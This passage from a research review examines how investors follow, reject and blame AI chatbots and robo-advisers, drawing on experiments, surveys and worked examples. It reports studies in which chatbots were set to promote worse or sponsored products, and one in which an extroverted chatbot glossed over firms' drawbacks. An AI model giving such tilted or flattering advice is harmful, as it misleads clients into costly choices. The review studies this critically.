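Investors with more actual knowledge of finance were less likely to follow bad advice. Participants took a four-question test on topics like interest and inflation. Among investors whom a chatbot steered towards the worse fund, each extra correct answer was associated with a 5-point higher chance of choosing the better one. Among those steered towards the better fund, test scores made no significant difference. Investors who knew more therefore seem to have rejected more bad advice without rejecting more good advice. But even the gap between no correct answers and four corresponds to only about 20 points, less than the 29-point effect of the bad advice, and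 people who score well may differ in other ways.

### Telling investors about the bank's interest

The researchers expected investors to discount the chatbot's advice if they knew that a bank could profit from it. In the bank version, another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the chatbot promoted. Investors knew that this person's bonus depended on their choice, but they still followed the chatbot about as much as investors who had heard nothing about a bank. With the bank, the share of investors who chose the better fund was 54.8 percentage points higher after good advice than after bad advice. Without the bank, the gap was 52.8 points, and the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

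This disclosure was weak, however, because the researchers did not tell investors how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it. An investor could conclude that the advice might be biased, but not in which direction, so the only useful response was to check the fees.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a more specific warning in an experiment outside finance. It asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot that actively promoted them. Warning people in advance and labelling each sponsored book "Sponsored" lowered the chatbot figure only to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

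A sponsored book may suit a reader as well as any other, so following the chatbot was not necessarily a mistake. But people could see from the labels exactly which recommendations to discount, and their weak response suggests that vague wording was not the only reason disclosure failed in the fund experiment.

### Why the chatbot was more persuasive than people

The chatbot had a clear advantage over ordinary participants. The bank version raised the share of investors choosing the better fund by 9.9 percentage points relative to ordinary participants when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by 13.6 points when it promoted the other. The chatbot's advantage over professional advisers is much less certain, because only 200 investors spoke to a professional. When advisers promoted the worse fund, the professionals' results did not differ significantly from the combined results of the two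 chatbot versions.

Greubel and colleagues searched the transcripts for an explanation of the chatbot's success. Conversation length did not explain it, since investors most often sent a single message to either kind of adviser. The chatbot mentioned costs in 91% of conversations, compared with 81% for humans, and used more analytical language, but neither difference explained its success. The gap between the chatbot and the human advisers barely changed when the researchers adjusted for types of argument, and it grew slightly when they adjusted for style.

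They then had GPT-5 mini read each transcript and rate the adviser's persuasiveness from 1 to 9, without telling it which funds investors had chosen or which advisers were human. The chatbot scored 6.2 on average and the humans 4.7. Each additional point on this scale was associated with a 6.6 percentage point higher chance that the investor chose the promoted fund. Adjusting for the score reduced the chatbot's advantage from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, which was no longer statistically significant. When the researchers also adjusted for style, the advantage was 6.3 percentage points and statistically significant.

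The researchers rightly call this explanation tentative. GPT-5 mini was rating advice it had written itself, and may have favoured its own style. Ratings from another company's model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, were similar, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule out a preference that language models share. A high score also doesn't show what made the advice convincing. Investors knew whether they were talking to a chatbot or a person, so some may have trusted the chatbot because they expected software to be good with numbers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show people identical advice and vary only its supposed source.

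### When a worse adviser is just as popular

A client who cannot check a recommendation might still recognize a bad adviser. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested this with four versions of a chatbot that used Llama-3.1 8B, a small language model. They recruited 64 people at a university and obtained usable data from 60. Each participant played a fictional investor from a written description, and the chatbot asked about the investor's preferences. The participant then discussed four companies' shares with the chatbot, one at a time, and ranked them.

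A financial expert had already scored how well each company matched the investor's three main preferences. The researchers compared the participant's ranking with the expert's using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. Swapping two adjacent shares in an otherwise perfect ranking of four gives 0.8.

Every participant tried two versions of a chatbot. One group compared a version that ignored the investor's preferences with one that used them. The other group compared two versions that both used the preferences but had different personalities, one conscientious and one extroverted.

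| Chatbot | Match with the expert's ranking | Satisfaction (out of 7) | Willingness to use it (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored preferences | 0.11 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Used preferences | 0.31 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

Participants were not significantly more satisfied with the chatbot that used the investor's preferences, and did not trust it significantly more. They were significantly more willing to use the extroverted chatbot than the conscientious one, although their rankings after talking to it were further from the expert's. The extroverted chatbot used more positive language and tended to pass over a company's serious drawbacks. The conscientious one expressed more doubt, and some participants described it as less confident.

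The study had only about 30 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction, and the difference between the two personalities' rankings could be due to chance. Participants were also choosing shares for a fictional person. In the much larger fund experiment, investors rated the chatbot only slightly lower when it promoted the worse fund (an average of 3.75 out of 5, compared with 4.08). People may therefore sense that advice is poor but not mind enough to reject it.

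Participants ranked the shares worst when the chatbot had got the investor's preferences wrong. When it had correctly identified more than half of them, the average correlation between the participants' rankings and the expert's was 0.48. Otherwise it was −0.23, so participants tended to prefer the less suitable shares. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot misled people. This is plausible, but some participants had confused basic terms, such as growth shares (in companies whose profits investors expect to rise quickly) and value shares (which look cheap for what the company earns or owns). The same confusion could have led them both to give the chatbot wrong information and to rank the shares badly. A real client faces a similar risk either way, because someone who describes their needs wrongly will also struggle to notice that the advice doesn't fit.

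### What young investors believe about AI

People are also more likely to accept advice if they think that someone has checked it or will cover their losses. On 24 July 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering buying some within a year. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 44% mistakenly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% mistakenly believed that they could get compensation from an official scheme if AI advice went wrong. General-purpose chatbots are not regulated, although a tool built specifically to give financial advice probably would be.

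Bad advice can look reasonable to follow when clients wrongly believe they will be compensated for their losses. Suppose again that free advice gains a client $100 if it is sound and costs $150 if the provider has tilted it. If the client expects to recover $100 of the loss, the advice needs only a 33% chance of being sound to seem worth following, down from 60%.

In the survey, 73% of respondents knew that AI can provide inaccurate information, and 86% understood that they should check its sources. Yet 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on what AI told them. Since 86% and 38% add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have thought this while also understanding that they should check AI's sources. The survey measured opinions, so it cannot show how many people have invested based solely on AI advice.

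### Why people follow advice in some settings and refuse it in others

The students in Germany who turned down an optimal robo-adviser, like the traders in Pisa, could get help only by handing decisions over to software. The students in Osaka who listened to a poor algorithm got free advice and kept the final decision, as did participants in the fund experiment. People may be more reluctant to give up control over a decision than to change their opinion about it. Merkle's finding that people follow ChatGPT's advice more readily than they choose it as an adviser fits this pattern.

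People also seem less likely to follow bad advice when they already have an answer of their own. In Osaka, practice cut the weight students gave the poor algorithm from 0.47 to 0.17 when they could enter any number. The Pisa traders had spent a week making their own decisions. The fund investors, by contrast, faced an unfamiliar pair of fees and had not committed to either fund before the adviser replied.

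Participants in studies of algorithm aversion have often seen the algorithm fail. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) gave people feedback after each of 40 share-price forecasts. The algorithm was right 70% of the time, so people could see it make about 12 mistakes. The fund investors consulted their adviser about a single choice and made it before they saw any result. However, people can refuse advice without seeing any mistakes, as the German students did.

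Familiarity with AI does not explain the difference well. About half the investors who used a chatbot in the fund experiment said they used generative AI daily or almost daily, but the Osaka students over-relied on an algorithm two years before ChatGPT appeared.

Real customers may be more cautious than people in experiments, who risk only small sums. The savings bank customers in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* were more willing to follow advice when a banker was also involved, but they already had a bank to turn to. Someone who asks a chatbot about a product they have never bought is more like the fund investors, because the advice is free, they have no answer of their own to compare it with, and they may not find out for years if it was wrong.

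## Who gets the credit and the blame in reported results

When clients see how their investments turned out, they have to decide how much of the result was due to the adviser, their own choices and luck. People tend to credit good results to their own skill and blame bad ones on luck or other people, which is called self-attribution. It can give a client a false picture of an adviser even after years of experience.

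### How unequal credit distorts an adviser's record

Suppose 60 of an AI adviser's 100 recommendations succeed and 40 fail. One client, who sees the adviser as a rival to their own judgment, blames it for all 40 failures but credits it with only 30 of the successes, believing they would have made the other 30 good choices anyway.

*Success rate this client sees = 30 ÷ (30 + 40) ≈ 43%*

Another client picked the adviser after long research and is proud of the choice. They credit the adviser with all 60 successes but excuse half the failures as bad luck.

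*Success rate this client sees = 60 ÷ (60 + 20) = 75%*

If the first client would succeed 50% of the time alone, they will under-rely on advice by dropping an adviser who is better than they are. The second client will over-rely if they would succeed 70% of the time alone, because they will keep following an adviser who is worse than they are. The same bias can therefore cause either error, depending on whether clients identify with their own judgment or with the adviser.

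Ignoring some of the results would do no harm if clients ignored successes and failures equally. Someone who disregarded half of each would count 30 successes and 20 failures, and would still see 60%. The distortion depends on the ratio between the two shares:

*Odds the client sees = true odds × (share of successes credited ÷ share of failures blamed)*

The true odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The first client halves them to 0.75, and the second doubles them to 3.

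More experience does not correct the error. Over 100 recommendations, chance typically moves the observed success rate by about 5 percentage points, and this shrinks as the number of recommendations grows. The bias moves it by 15 to 17 points regardless of the number. After 1,000 recommendations, the first client would still see a success rate of about 43% and would feel more confident in that figure.

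### How investors explain their own returns

Hoffmann and Post (2014), in *Self-attribution bias in consumer financial decision-making*, looked for this bias among clients of a large discount brokerage by matching survey answers to trading records. The higher a client's returns in the previous period, the more they agreed that their recent performance accurately reflected their investment skills. Market returns had no such effect.

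In responding to that statement, clients were judging whether their results were a fair measure of their skill, not how skilled they were. Their ratings of their own skill could reasonably rise after a good year. But luck affects returns about as much in good years as in bad ones, so a consistent client would give the same answer to the statement after both. Some clients with high returns may have been skilled and known it, but this probably explains only a small part of the pattern, because so much of a typical investor's return is luck.

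Those clients were judging their own performance, whereas an adviser adds another possible explanation for each result. In the experiments in *When success doesn't stick*, feedback changed people's expectations of their future performance about half as much when they thought an outside agent had caused the result. People with higher self-esteem tended to credit themselves for better-than-expected results, while those with lower self-esteem learned more from setbacks. A single correction for self-attribution would therefore suit some clients and mislead others.

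### Gains and losses with an algorithm

Kovalchuk (2026), in *Who Leads the Trade?*, studied how people share credit and blame with an algorithm. In a trading simulator, 88 participants each made 15 paid trades. They took a lot of responsibility for gains and much less for losses, and they rated the algorithm's influence on their decisions higher after a loss.

A result cannot change how much the advice influenced the decision, so Kovalchuk interprets the higher ratings as exaggeration after the fact. Some of the ratings could be accurate if participants lost more often when they had relied on the algorithm. But the overall pattern matches that of the client who sees a success rate of 43%.

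Participants who had chosen to ignore the algorithm felt less regret. Kovalchuk concludes that financial software should keep its users involved in decisions rather than automate them fully. Involving clients may make losses easier to bear, but it could also make them poorer, because someone who feels little regret after ignoring good advice has less reason to follow it next time. People who ignore an algorithm may also be more confident to begin with, and less prone to regret.

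Regret may depend little on whether the adviser is a machine. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people to imagine three decisions that turned out badly, including a stock market investment. Some read that they had followed advice that proved wrong, and others that they had rejected advice that proved right. Overall, regret was no higher with an AI adviser than with a human expert, but the questions about regret were too unreliable to rule out a difference.

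Participants were much more willing to consult the same adviser again if they had rejected its good advice than if they had followed its bad advice. They had lost out either way, so they seem to have judged the adviser by whether it was right. Real clients could do the same if they knew what the advice they rejected would have earned, but they seldom check.

Working with an AI can increase the blame a person receives for a team's mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants. The experiments described a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants. It was unclear which member had caused the mistake. Participants held the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate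 was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined being that human themselves. They also saw the AI as less free to choose its actions.

These results are compatible with those from the trading simulator because the studies made different comparisons. Kovalchuk compared gains with losses, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one after a mistake. A trader might accept less responsibility for losses than for gains, but still accept more responsibility for a loss than they would with a human colleague. The participants in the bank experiments also had no money of their own to lose. The evidence on wrongdoing is mixed, however. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, found that people held AI morally responsible when they themselves had transgressed, but not when other people had.

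Clients with several advisers may also blame the wrong one. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people play a naval battle game with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, players divided their aircraft between the two tasks. After a bad game, they often failed to identify which decisions had caused the poor result. They tended to blame one of the advisers, and changed their strategy in ways that had little to do with the real cause. The experiment was small and did not involve finance, but someone who consults both a chatbot and a robo-adviser faces a similar problem, with delays of years instead of minutes.

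### Delegating to have someone to blame

If people like to blame others for losses, they might hire an adviser partly for that purpose. In *Robo-advisers are easy to blame*, the investment newsletter klementoninvesting speculated that this helps explain why participants in a Swedish experiment preferred an algorithm to a human professional. The experiment gives this idea little support.

In *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2020) asked 550 working Swedes to make 25 investment decisions each. For each decision, participants divided 100 kronor (about $11) between two or five assets whose returns depended on a coin toss. They could then replace all their decisions with those of a money manager. The researchers randomly offered each participant one of three kinds: a finance professional with a fixed fee, a professional who would earn exactly what the client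 earned, or an algorithm. Participants also rated how much they trusted such managers and how readily they blamed other people.

| Manager on offer | Participants who delegated | Difference linked to shifting blame | Difference linked to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, fixed fee | 16.9% | +5.7 points | +6.8 points |
| Professional, same earnings as client | 25.9% | +2.6 points | +12.1 points |
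| Algorithm | 37.9% | +5.3 points | +17.4 points |

The last two columns show how much more likely people were to delegate if they scored one standard deviation higher on blame-shifting or trust. Across all three groups combined, the figure for blame-shifting was 4.5 points and statistically significant. Within individual groups, it was significant only for the professional with a fixed fee.

People who readily blame others were therefore somewhat more likely to delegate. But this link was not clearly stronger for the algorithm than for the professionals, as it should have been if algorithms were popular because they are easy to blame. Trust better predicted who would choose the algorithm, but it cannot explain why the algorithm was the most popular manager, because participants trusted algorithms less than professionals on average. The instructions may have mattered more, since they stated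 that the algorithm would maximise participants' expected profit at their chosen level of risk, which nobody could promise of a human.

Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026), in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, looked for blame-shifting in people's behavior. About 800 investors faced several tasks, the simplest of which was a choice between two lotteries with the same prizes. One lottery paid the larger prize on heads and the other on tails, so nobody could choose better than anyone else. Investors could still pay to use an earlier participant's choice. The price was 10 pence in some sessions and £1 in others, or about 1.5% and 15% of average earnings.

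A surprisingly large share of investors delegated even this choice, including when they could not see how much the earlier participants had earned. Freer and colleagues interpret this as blame-shifting, but their use of the term also covers a dislike of making decisions. The experiment cannot distinguish investors who wanted someone to blame from those who preferred not to choose. In tasks where skill did matter, some investors rewarded luck by picking a person with high earnings but a poor rating for decision quality.

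### Blame and the willingness to sell at a loss

Having someone to blame also affects which investments people sell. Chang, Solomon and Westerfield (2013), in *Looking for Someone to Blame*, propose that investors hold on to losing shares because selling would mean admitting that buying them was a mistake. Someone who owns a managed fund can blame the fund manager instead, and then sell.

Chang and colleagues tested this with records from 1991 to 1996 covering 73,558 American households. The table shows how likely investors were to sell a holding in months when they sold something.

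| Type of investment | Sold if it had lost | Sold if it had gained |
|---|---|---|
| Individual shares | 21.7% | 25.6% |
| Share funds | 32.5% | 25.9% |

Investors treated gains on shares and funds almost identically, but they were much more willing to realise losses on funds. They therefore showed the usual disposition effect with shares and the reverse with funds. Both patterns also appeared among people who owned both shares and funds, so differences between types of investor cannot fully explain them. In index funds, where the manager makes few decisions and is harder to blame, investors were about equally likely to realise gains and losses.

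Another explanation is that investors treat a fund's losses as evidence that its manager lacks skill. To test this, the researchers had 520 finance students trade either shares or managed funds for 12 weeks with an imaginary $100,000. The game counted towards 10% of their course grade. For some students trading funds, the website replaced "buy" and "sell" with "hire" and "fire" and linked to the managers' biographies. With the ordinary wording, students were about 6 percentage points less likely to sell a fund that had gained than one that had lost. With the new wording and links, the gap was 27 points.

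Other students saw a reminder of the reasons they had given for each purchase. Students trading shares were 3.5 points less likely to sell gains than losses without reminders, but 12.2 points more likely with them. Reminders had the opposite effect on students trading funds, who became even quicker to sell losses. Learning about the investments seems unlikely to explain this, because the reminders contained no new information about them.

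A robo-adviser that picks a client's investments could serve as a scapegoat in the same way as a fund manager, although Chang and colleagues did not test algorithms. Blaming it could help clients sell bad investments they would otherwise have kept. This may have contributed to the weaker disposition effect among the Indian brokerage's customers after they started using its share-picking tool. But clients could just as easily dismiss a good adviser after bad luck. They may also blame the adviser instead of learning from a loss. Among students who traded funds and saw reminders, those who finished with a loss reported learning much less than those who finished with a profit.

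### Surveys of money made and lost

In *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI Lost*, Kessel (2025) reported on a survey by the company Pearl.com in which 19% of respondents said they had lost more than $100 by following AI's financial advice. Among Gen Z investors, the figure was 27%.

It is unclear whom the 19% refers to. The headline describes people who took financial advice from AI, but a summary by the CFP Board, which certifies financial planners in the US, describes Americans in general. If 14% of adults take such advice, as Gallup's survey suggests, about 27 in every 1,000 adults lost money this way under the first reading, compared with 190 under the second.

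Even an accurate count of losses would be a poor measure of the quality of the advice. Suppose a chatbot sensibly recommends a broad share fund with an expected return of 7% a year and a standard deviation of 15%. If returns are normally distributed, a client who invests $10,000 has about a 30% chance of losing more than $100 in the first year. A client who invests $1,000 in the same fund has only a 13% chance, because the fund would have to fall by more than 10% rather than 1%. A survey could therefore find more "victims" of AI among people who invested larger sums, even though everyone followed the same good advice.

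Respondents also have to remember whether AI caused the loss, and Kovalchuk's results suggest that a loss affects this memory. Suppose 1,000 people discuss a purchase with a chatbot, and 600 gain while 400 lose. If three-quarters of the losers but only half of the winners later remember the chatbot as the reason they bought, the survey will record 300 losses and 300 gains from AI advice, a failure rate of 50% instead of the true 40%. Proud users could lower the figure by crediting the chatbot with gains they would have made anyway.

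The choice of respondents affects the results. A survey of current users makes AI advice look better because it leaves out people who lost money and gave up on AI. An open invitation to describe experiences with AI may attract people with a grievance, which makes the advice look worse. Sponsors can also have an interest in the answer. In its summary, the CFP Board used the survey to argue that a human adviser, such as one of the planners it certifies, is worth paying for. The figures may still be accurate, but they cannot support that conclusion because they include no comparison with people who followed a human adviser or nobody at all.

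### What to measure instead

Account records avoid most memory errors, as long as the calculation adjusts for deposits and withdrawals. A client whose balance rises from $10,000 to $12,000 may feel successful, but if they added $2,500 during the year, they lost $500.

The next step is to deduct all fees and allow for risk. Suppose a client follows a chatbot into shares with a beta of 1.6, the average for the portfolios that Carlin and colleagues collected, and earns 12% after fees. The market rises 10% and savings accounts pay 2%. A simple benchmark is the return that the same exposure to the market would have earned:

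*2% + 1.6 × (10% − 2%) = 14.8%*

The client beat the market but fell 2.8 percentage points short of what they could have expected for the risk.

The most important comparison is with what would have happened if the client had ignored the advice. Suppose two clients each invest $10,000. The first had planned to buy a single company's shares, but a chatbot persuades them to buy a diversified fund. Over the year, the fund loses 5.5% after fees and the company's shares lose 30%. The second had planned to buy an index fund that charges 0.05%, but the chatbot recommends an equivalent fund that charges 0.75%. The index rises 8%.

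| Original plan | Result with the advice | Result without it | What the client would tell a survey | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's shares | $9,450 | $7,000 | AI lost me $550 | +$2,450 |
| Cheap index fund | $10,725 | $10,795 | AI made me $725 | −$70 |

Both survey answers would be accurate about the change in the account but wrong about whether the advice helped. To make the right comparison, a client should write down their plan before asking for advice, because the result can distort their memory of that plan. They should also save the conversation, since a brokerage's records do not include what a chatbot recommended. They should record the advice they reject and what it would have earned, because without this they can discover over-reliance but not under-reliance.

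Such a record prevents unequal credit, but luck still affects the results. A client with only a few results should therefore still judge the advice mainly by its costs and risk.

Researchers can reduce the effect of luck by studying many clients. The most reliable method is to offer the advice to a random half of them and compare the accounts of everyone who was offered it with everyone else's. Even then, a thousand clients observed for one year provide much less evidence about returns than a thousand independent results would, because clients who hold the same funds have the same good or bad year.

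## Choosing between advice, automatic action and full delegation

A firm that offers automated advice has to decide what happens when the client does nothing. Suppose a client wants 60% of their savings in shares, and a rising market has pushed this to 65%. The software can recommend a sale and leave the client to make it, or watch the account and send an email when the gap reaches 5 points. It can also sell the excess shares unless the client stops it, an approach called default implementation. Or the client can hand over the account and give up the right to stop individual trades.

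| Arrangement | If the client does nothing | Under-reliance | When the software is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The portfolio stays as it is | Common, because following advice takes effort | Harms only clients who act on it |
| Alerts | The portfolio stays as it is | Less common, because the client gets a prompt when action is due | Harms clients who approve without checking |
| Default implementation | The software trades | Rare, because refusing takes effort | Harms everyone who doesn't notice and object |
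| Delegation without override | The software trades | None after signing up, though some people won't sign up | Harms every client until they leave or the firm fixes it |

### Advice that the client has to carry out

People usually follow advice only partly when they are free to ignore it. In the pension experiment *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants chose a portfolio and could revise it after seeing a recommendation from one of two OpenAI models. On average, they moved 37% of the way towards the recommendation. Among those who revised their portfolios, GPT-4 Turbo's recommendations increased portfolio risk and GPT-4o's reduced it, but neither significantly improved the Sharpe ratio. Partial reliance limits both the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice. For example, if a model recommended 20 percentage points too much in shares, a client who started at the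 right level and moved by the average proportion would end up about 7 points too high.

Advice alone can still improve real portfolios. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied an American wealth management platform that introduced a chatbot adviser in November 2024. Using the chatbot increased investment in index funds relative to individual shares by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced the expected return that investors gave up through poor diversification by 0.43 points on average, and by 1.01 points among the less diversified. Baldinger compared changes among investors who started using the chatbot at different times, but investors chose when to start, so some may have already decided to improve their portfolios.

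### Ten weeks with and without a default

Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, separated the benefit of receiving good advice from the benefit of having software carry it out. In May 2022 they recruited 1,000 UK adults through Prolific and invited them to join a ten-week investment game. They told one group that an algorithm would give them weekly advice suited to their attitude to risk, and another that the algorithm would invest for them unless they overrode it. They did not mention an algorithm to the control group. About 80% of each group signed up, so the offer of robo-advice did not attract more people to the market.

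In the end 742 people took part: 256 in the control group, 242 with advice and 244 with the default. Each started with £50 in experimental money, and the researchers paid 100 of them, chosen at random, the final value of their portfolio. Every week, one of three equally likely outcomes determined what each £1 invested became:

| Asset | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
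| A | £0.90 | £0.90 | £0.90 | Weeks 1–10 |
| B | £2.80 | £0.10 | £0.10 | Weeks 1–10 |
| C | £0.10 | £2.80 | £0.10 | Weeks 4–10 |
| D | £1.20 | £1.20 | £0.36 | Weeks 7–10 |

Asset A represents cash that loses value to inflation. B and C both return £1 on average, but a cautious investor should hold equal amounts of each, because £1 split between them becomes £1.45 in two of the three outcomes. D is a dominated option because a mix of 40% A, 30% B and 30% C pays more in every outcome (£1.23, £1.23 and £0.42). D looks attractive because it beats each of the other assets individually in two of the three outcomes.

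How much an investor should hold in A depends on their attitude to risk. Before the game, participants chose one of five lotteries, ranging from a certain 95p to an even chance of 5p or about £2.08. The researchers used this choice to estimate each person's risk aversion and calculate their best portfolio, which the algorithm then recommended. From week 4, that portfolio held 93% in A for the most cautious type, 76% for the middle type, and none for someone indifferent to risk.

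To measure mistakes, Lambrecht and colleagues used the certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed sum that a person would value as highly as a risky portfolio. They calculated it each week, per £1 invested, for both the best portfolio and the one the participant held:

*Loss = £50 × (product of the ten best weekly values − product of the ten actual weekly values)*

For example, keeping everything in A for ten weeks would cost someone indifferent to risk £32.57, but the most cautious type only about 55p.

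| | No advice | Advice | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |
| Rebalanced in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Balanced B and C correctly | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Money in dominated asset D, weeks 7–10 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Held only A in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Visited the website in week 10 | 36% | 42% | 56% |

Advice alone reduced the average loss by £4.63, and the default reduced it by a further £2.82. Both differences were statistically significant. The default helped most with rebalancing and with balancing B and C, which could require action every week. It added almost nothing for asset D, probably because participants only had to avoid buying it.

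Lambrecht and colleagues conclude that robo-advice kept people in the market for longer, based partly on how many held only A. This measure favours the default. In the other two groups, the money started in A and stayed there until the participant moved it, so someone who never touched their portfolio counted as out of the market. With the default, the same person would usually have counted as in the market. Website visits do not have this problem, and they were also significantly more common with the default. Advice alone did not significantly increase visits compared with no advice.

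Even so, a default can address the problem of people leaving money in cash through inaction. Lambrecht and colleagues cite a UK survey in which more than 40% of adults with at least £10,000 to invest held all of it in cash savings. They also cite a 2012 study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, in which a bank's portfolio advice had no significant overall effect on the customers who received it, though it helped those who followed it.

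Since the algorithm's portfolio was also the benchmark, the default group's entire £2.55 loss came from overriding it. Participants switched to a worse portfolio in about 10% of weeks. One emailed the researchers that "Asset D is clearly the most attractive of the choices" and planned to keep overruling the algorithm. Participants with the default also strayed further from the algorithm's recommendations after a week in which every risky asset lost money, although the loss was bad luck and no reason to doubt it.

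Some overrides may have been more sensible than they look. The benchmark treats one lottery choice as an accurate measure of a person's attitude to risk, so an override counts as a mistake even if the person was correcting a poor estimate of their preferences. The experiment also cannot show whether participants would have caught a faulty algorithm, because this one was designed to be right.

### Alerts in French savings plans

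Alerts tell clients when action is due but leave the decision to them. In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, Bianchi and Brière (2024) studied a robo-adviser that a French asset manager introduced in workplace savings plans in August 2017. The records came from Amundi, where Brière works. Employees in these plans receive a sum each year to divide among funds that their employer offers. The robo-adviser asks about their experience, attitude to risk and investment horizon, then proposes a portfolio and sets it up if they accept. If the portfolio drifts too far from this target, the service emails the employee, who can log in and approve the trades needed to restore the target or ignore the message. Subscribers received an alert in 8.6% of months, or about once a year.

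Clients kept full control, but few signed up. By November 2018, 646,884 employees had access to the service. About 190,000 started signing up, but only 14,635, or 2.3% of those with access, subscribed.

Bianchi and Brière compared subscribers with a sample of people who had started signing up but then declined. They knew the rule that triggered alerts, so they could work out when those people would have received one. They could then compare people whose portfolios had drifted, with and without an email alert. The alert raised the probability of rebalancing that month by about 29 percentage points, compared with a baseline of 10%. It also brought the portion in shares about 4 points closer to the target, a large effect given that the average gap at the time of an alert was 6.2 points.

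Subscribers' returns rose by 2.6 percentage points a year relative to those of people who had declined. Part of this gain came from the new portfolio they received on joining. To isolate the effect of later rebalancing, the researchers compared subscribers with 1,295 people who had declined but already held close to the recommended amount in shares. Subscribers' returns rose by 1.2 percentage points a year relative to this group's.

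Much of these gains may be due to the period studied. To check for luck, the researchers estimated expected returns from each fund's exposure to broad market movements and found a similar gain. But this method uses the markets' actual movements each month, so the estimate is still higher for someone who happened to hold more shares in good months. When the researchers assumed constant expected returns instead, the gain from subscribing fell to between 0.5 and 1 point a year. The evidence that alerts changed behaviour is stronger than the evidence for the size of the gain.

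### What automatic rebalancing would have added

Automation had plenty of room to increase rebalancing, because subscribers rebalanced after only 44% of alerts. When they did rebalance, they followed the software's suggestion about 85% of the time. In the falling markets of late 2018 and early 2020, they rebalanced after 22.5% of alerts, compared with 48% at other times.

Bianchi and Brière estimated the value of automation by comparing what each subscriber earned in the month after an alert with what they would have earned if the software had immediately made every trade it suggested. On average, automation would have added 0.054 percentage points a year, or €5.40 on a €10,000 account. The paper's introduction gives an even smaller figure of 0.025 points. From September 2017 to June 2021, subscribers earned a cumulative return of 12.61%, which automation would have raised to 12.85%.

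In an interview for Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), Bianchi argued that keeping people involved costs very little and may help them learn. He acknowledged that it is still unclear whether greater engagement leads to lasting financial skill.

The calculation assumes that subscribers would have joined an automatic service, kept the same target and otherwise managed their accounts the same way. It also assumes that rebalancing is free, which was true in these plans but isn't true everywhere.

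More importantly, it measures only returns, while the main purpose of rebalancing is to keep risk at the level the client chose. A client who ignores an alert to sell shares may earn more if the market keeps rising, but will carry more risk than they wanted. A small difference in returns therefore does not prove that automation has little value. The effect on returns also varies widely around the average. Automation would have added 2.9 points a year for a subscriber near the top 5% of the range and reduced returns by 1.3 points for one near the bottom 5%.

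Automatic action was much more valuable in the ten-week experiment than for the French subscribers, probably because doing nothing was more costly in the experiment. An asset could nearly triple in value or lose 90% in a week, and participants without the default started with their money in A. The French subscribers had already accepted a suitable portfolio when they joined, and their funds drifted slowly enough to trigger only about one alert a year. The experiment's measure of loss also counted the harm from taking the wrong amount of risk.

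### Clients who intervene

Clients can also interfere with software that manages their investments. Choukhmane and colleagues cite *AI meets DIY* (2026), in which Moss, Wegner and Zechman used data from an AI-powered investment adviser. Investors acted on its recommendations, but greater user intervention was associated with worse risk-adjusted performance.

This association does not show that intervening caused the worse results. Clients might intervene because their portfolios are already doing badly, or a turbulent market might both hurt returns and prompt clients to intervene. Clients who tend to intervene may also differ from others in skill or appetite for risk.

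The Pisa trading experiment provides better causal evidence, because the researchers decided who could override the active algorithm, and the people who could override it traded worse. The freedom to override can therefore do harm when the algorithm is good, but it could protect clients if the algorithm makes serious mistakes.

### How good the software has to be

A default increases the number of clients who end up with the software's choice, whether it is good or bad. Suppose again that a sound recommendation gains a client $100 and an unsound one costs $150. With advice alone, clients might follow 65% of sound recommendations and 46% of unsound ones, as investors did with the chatbot in the index fund experiment. Suppose a default raises these rates to 90% and 85%, while delegation without override raises both to 100%. The default's rates are assumptions, as the ten-week experiment tested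 only good software. If *p* is the proportion of recommendations that are sound:

*Average gain = $100 × p × sound advice followed − $150 × (1 − p) × unsound advice followed*

| Recommendations that are sound | Advice | Default implementation | Delegation without override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$2 | −$19 | −$25 |
| 60% | $11 | $3 | $0 |
| 70% | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| 80% | $38 | $47 | $50 |
| 90% | $52 | $68 | $75 |

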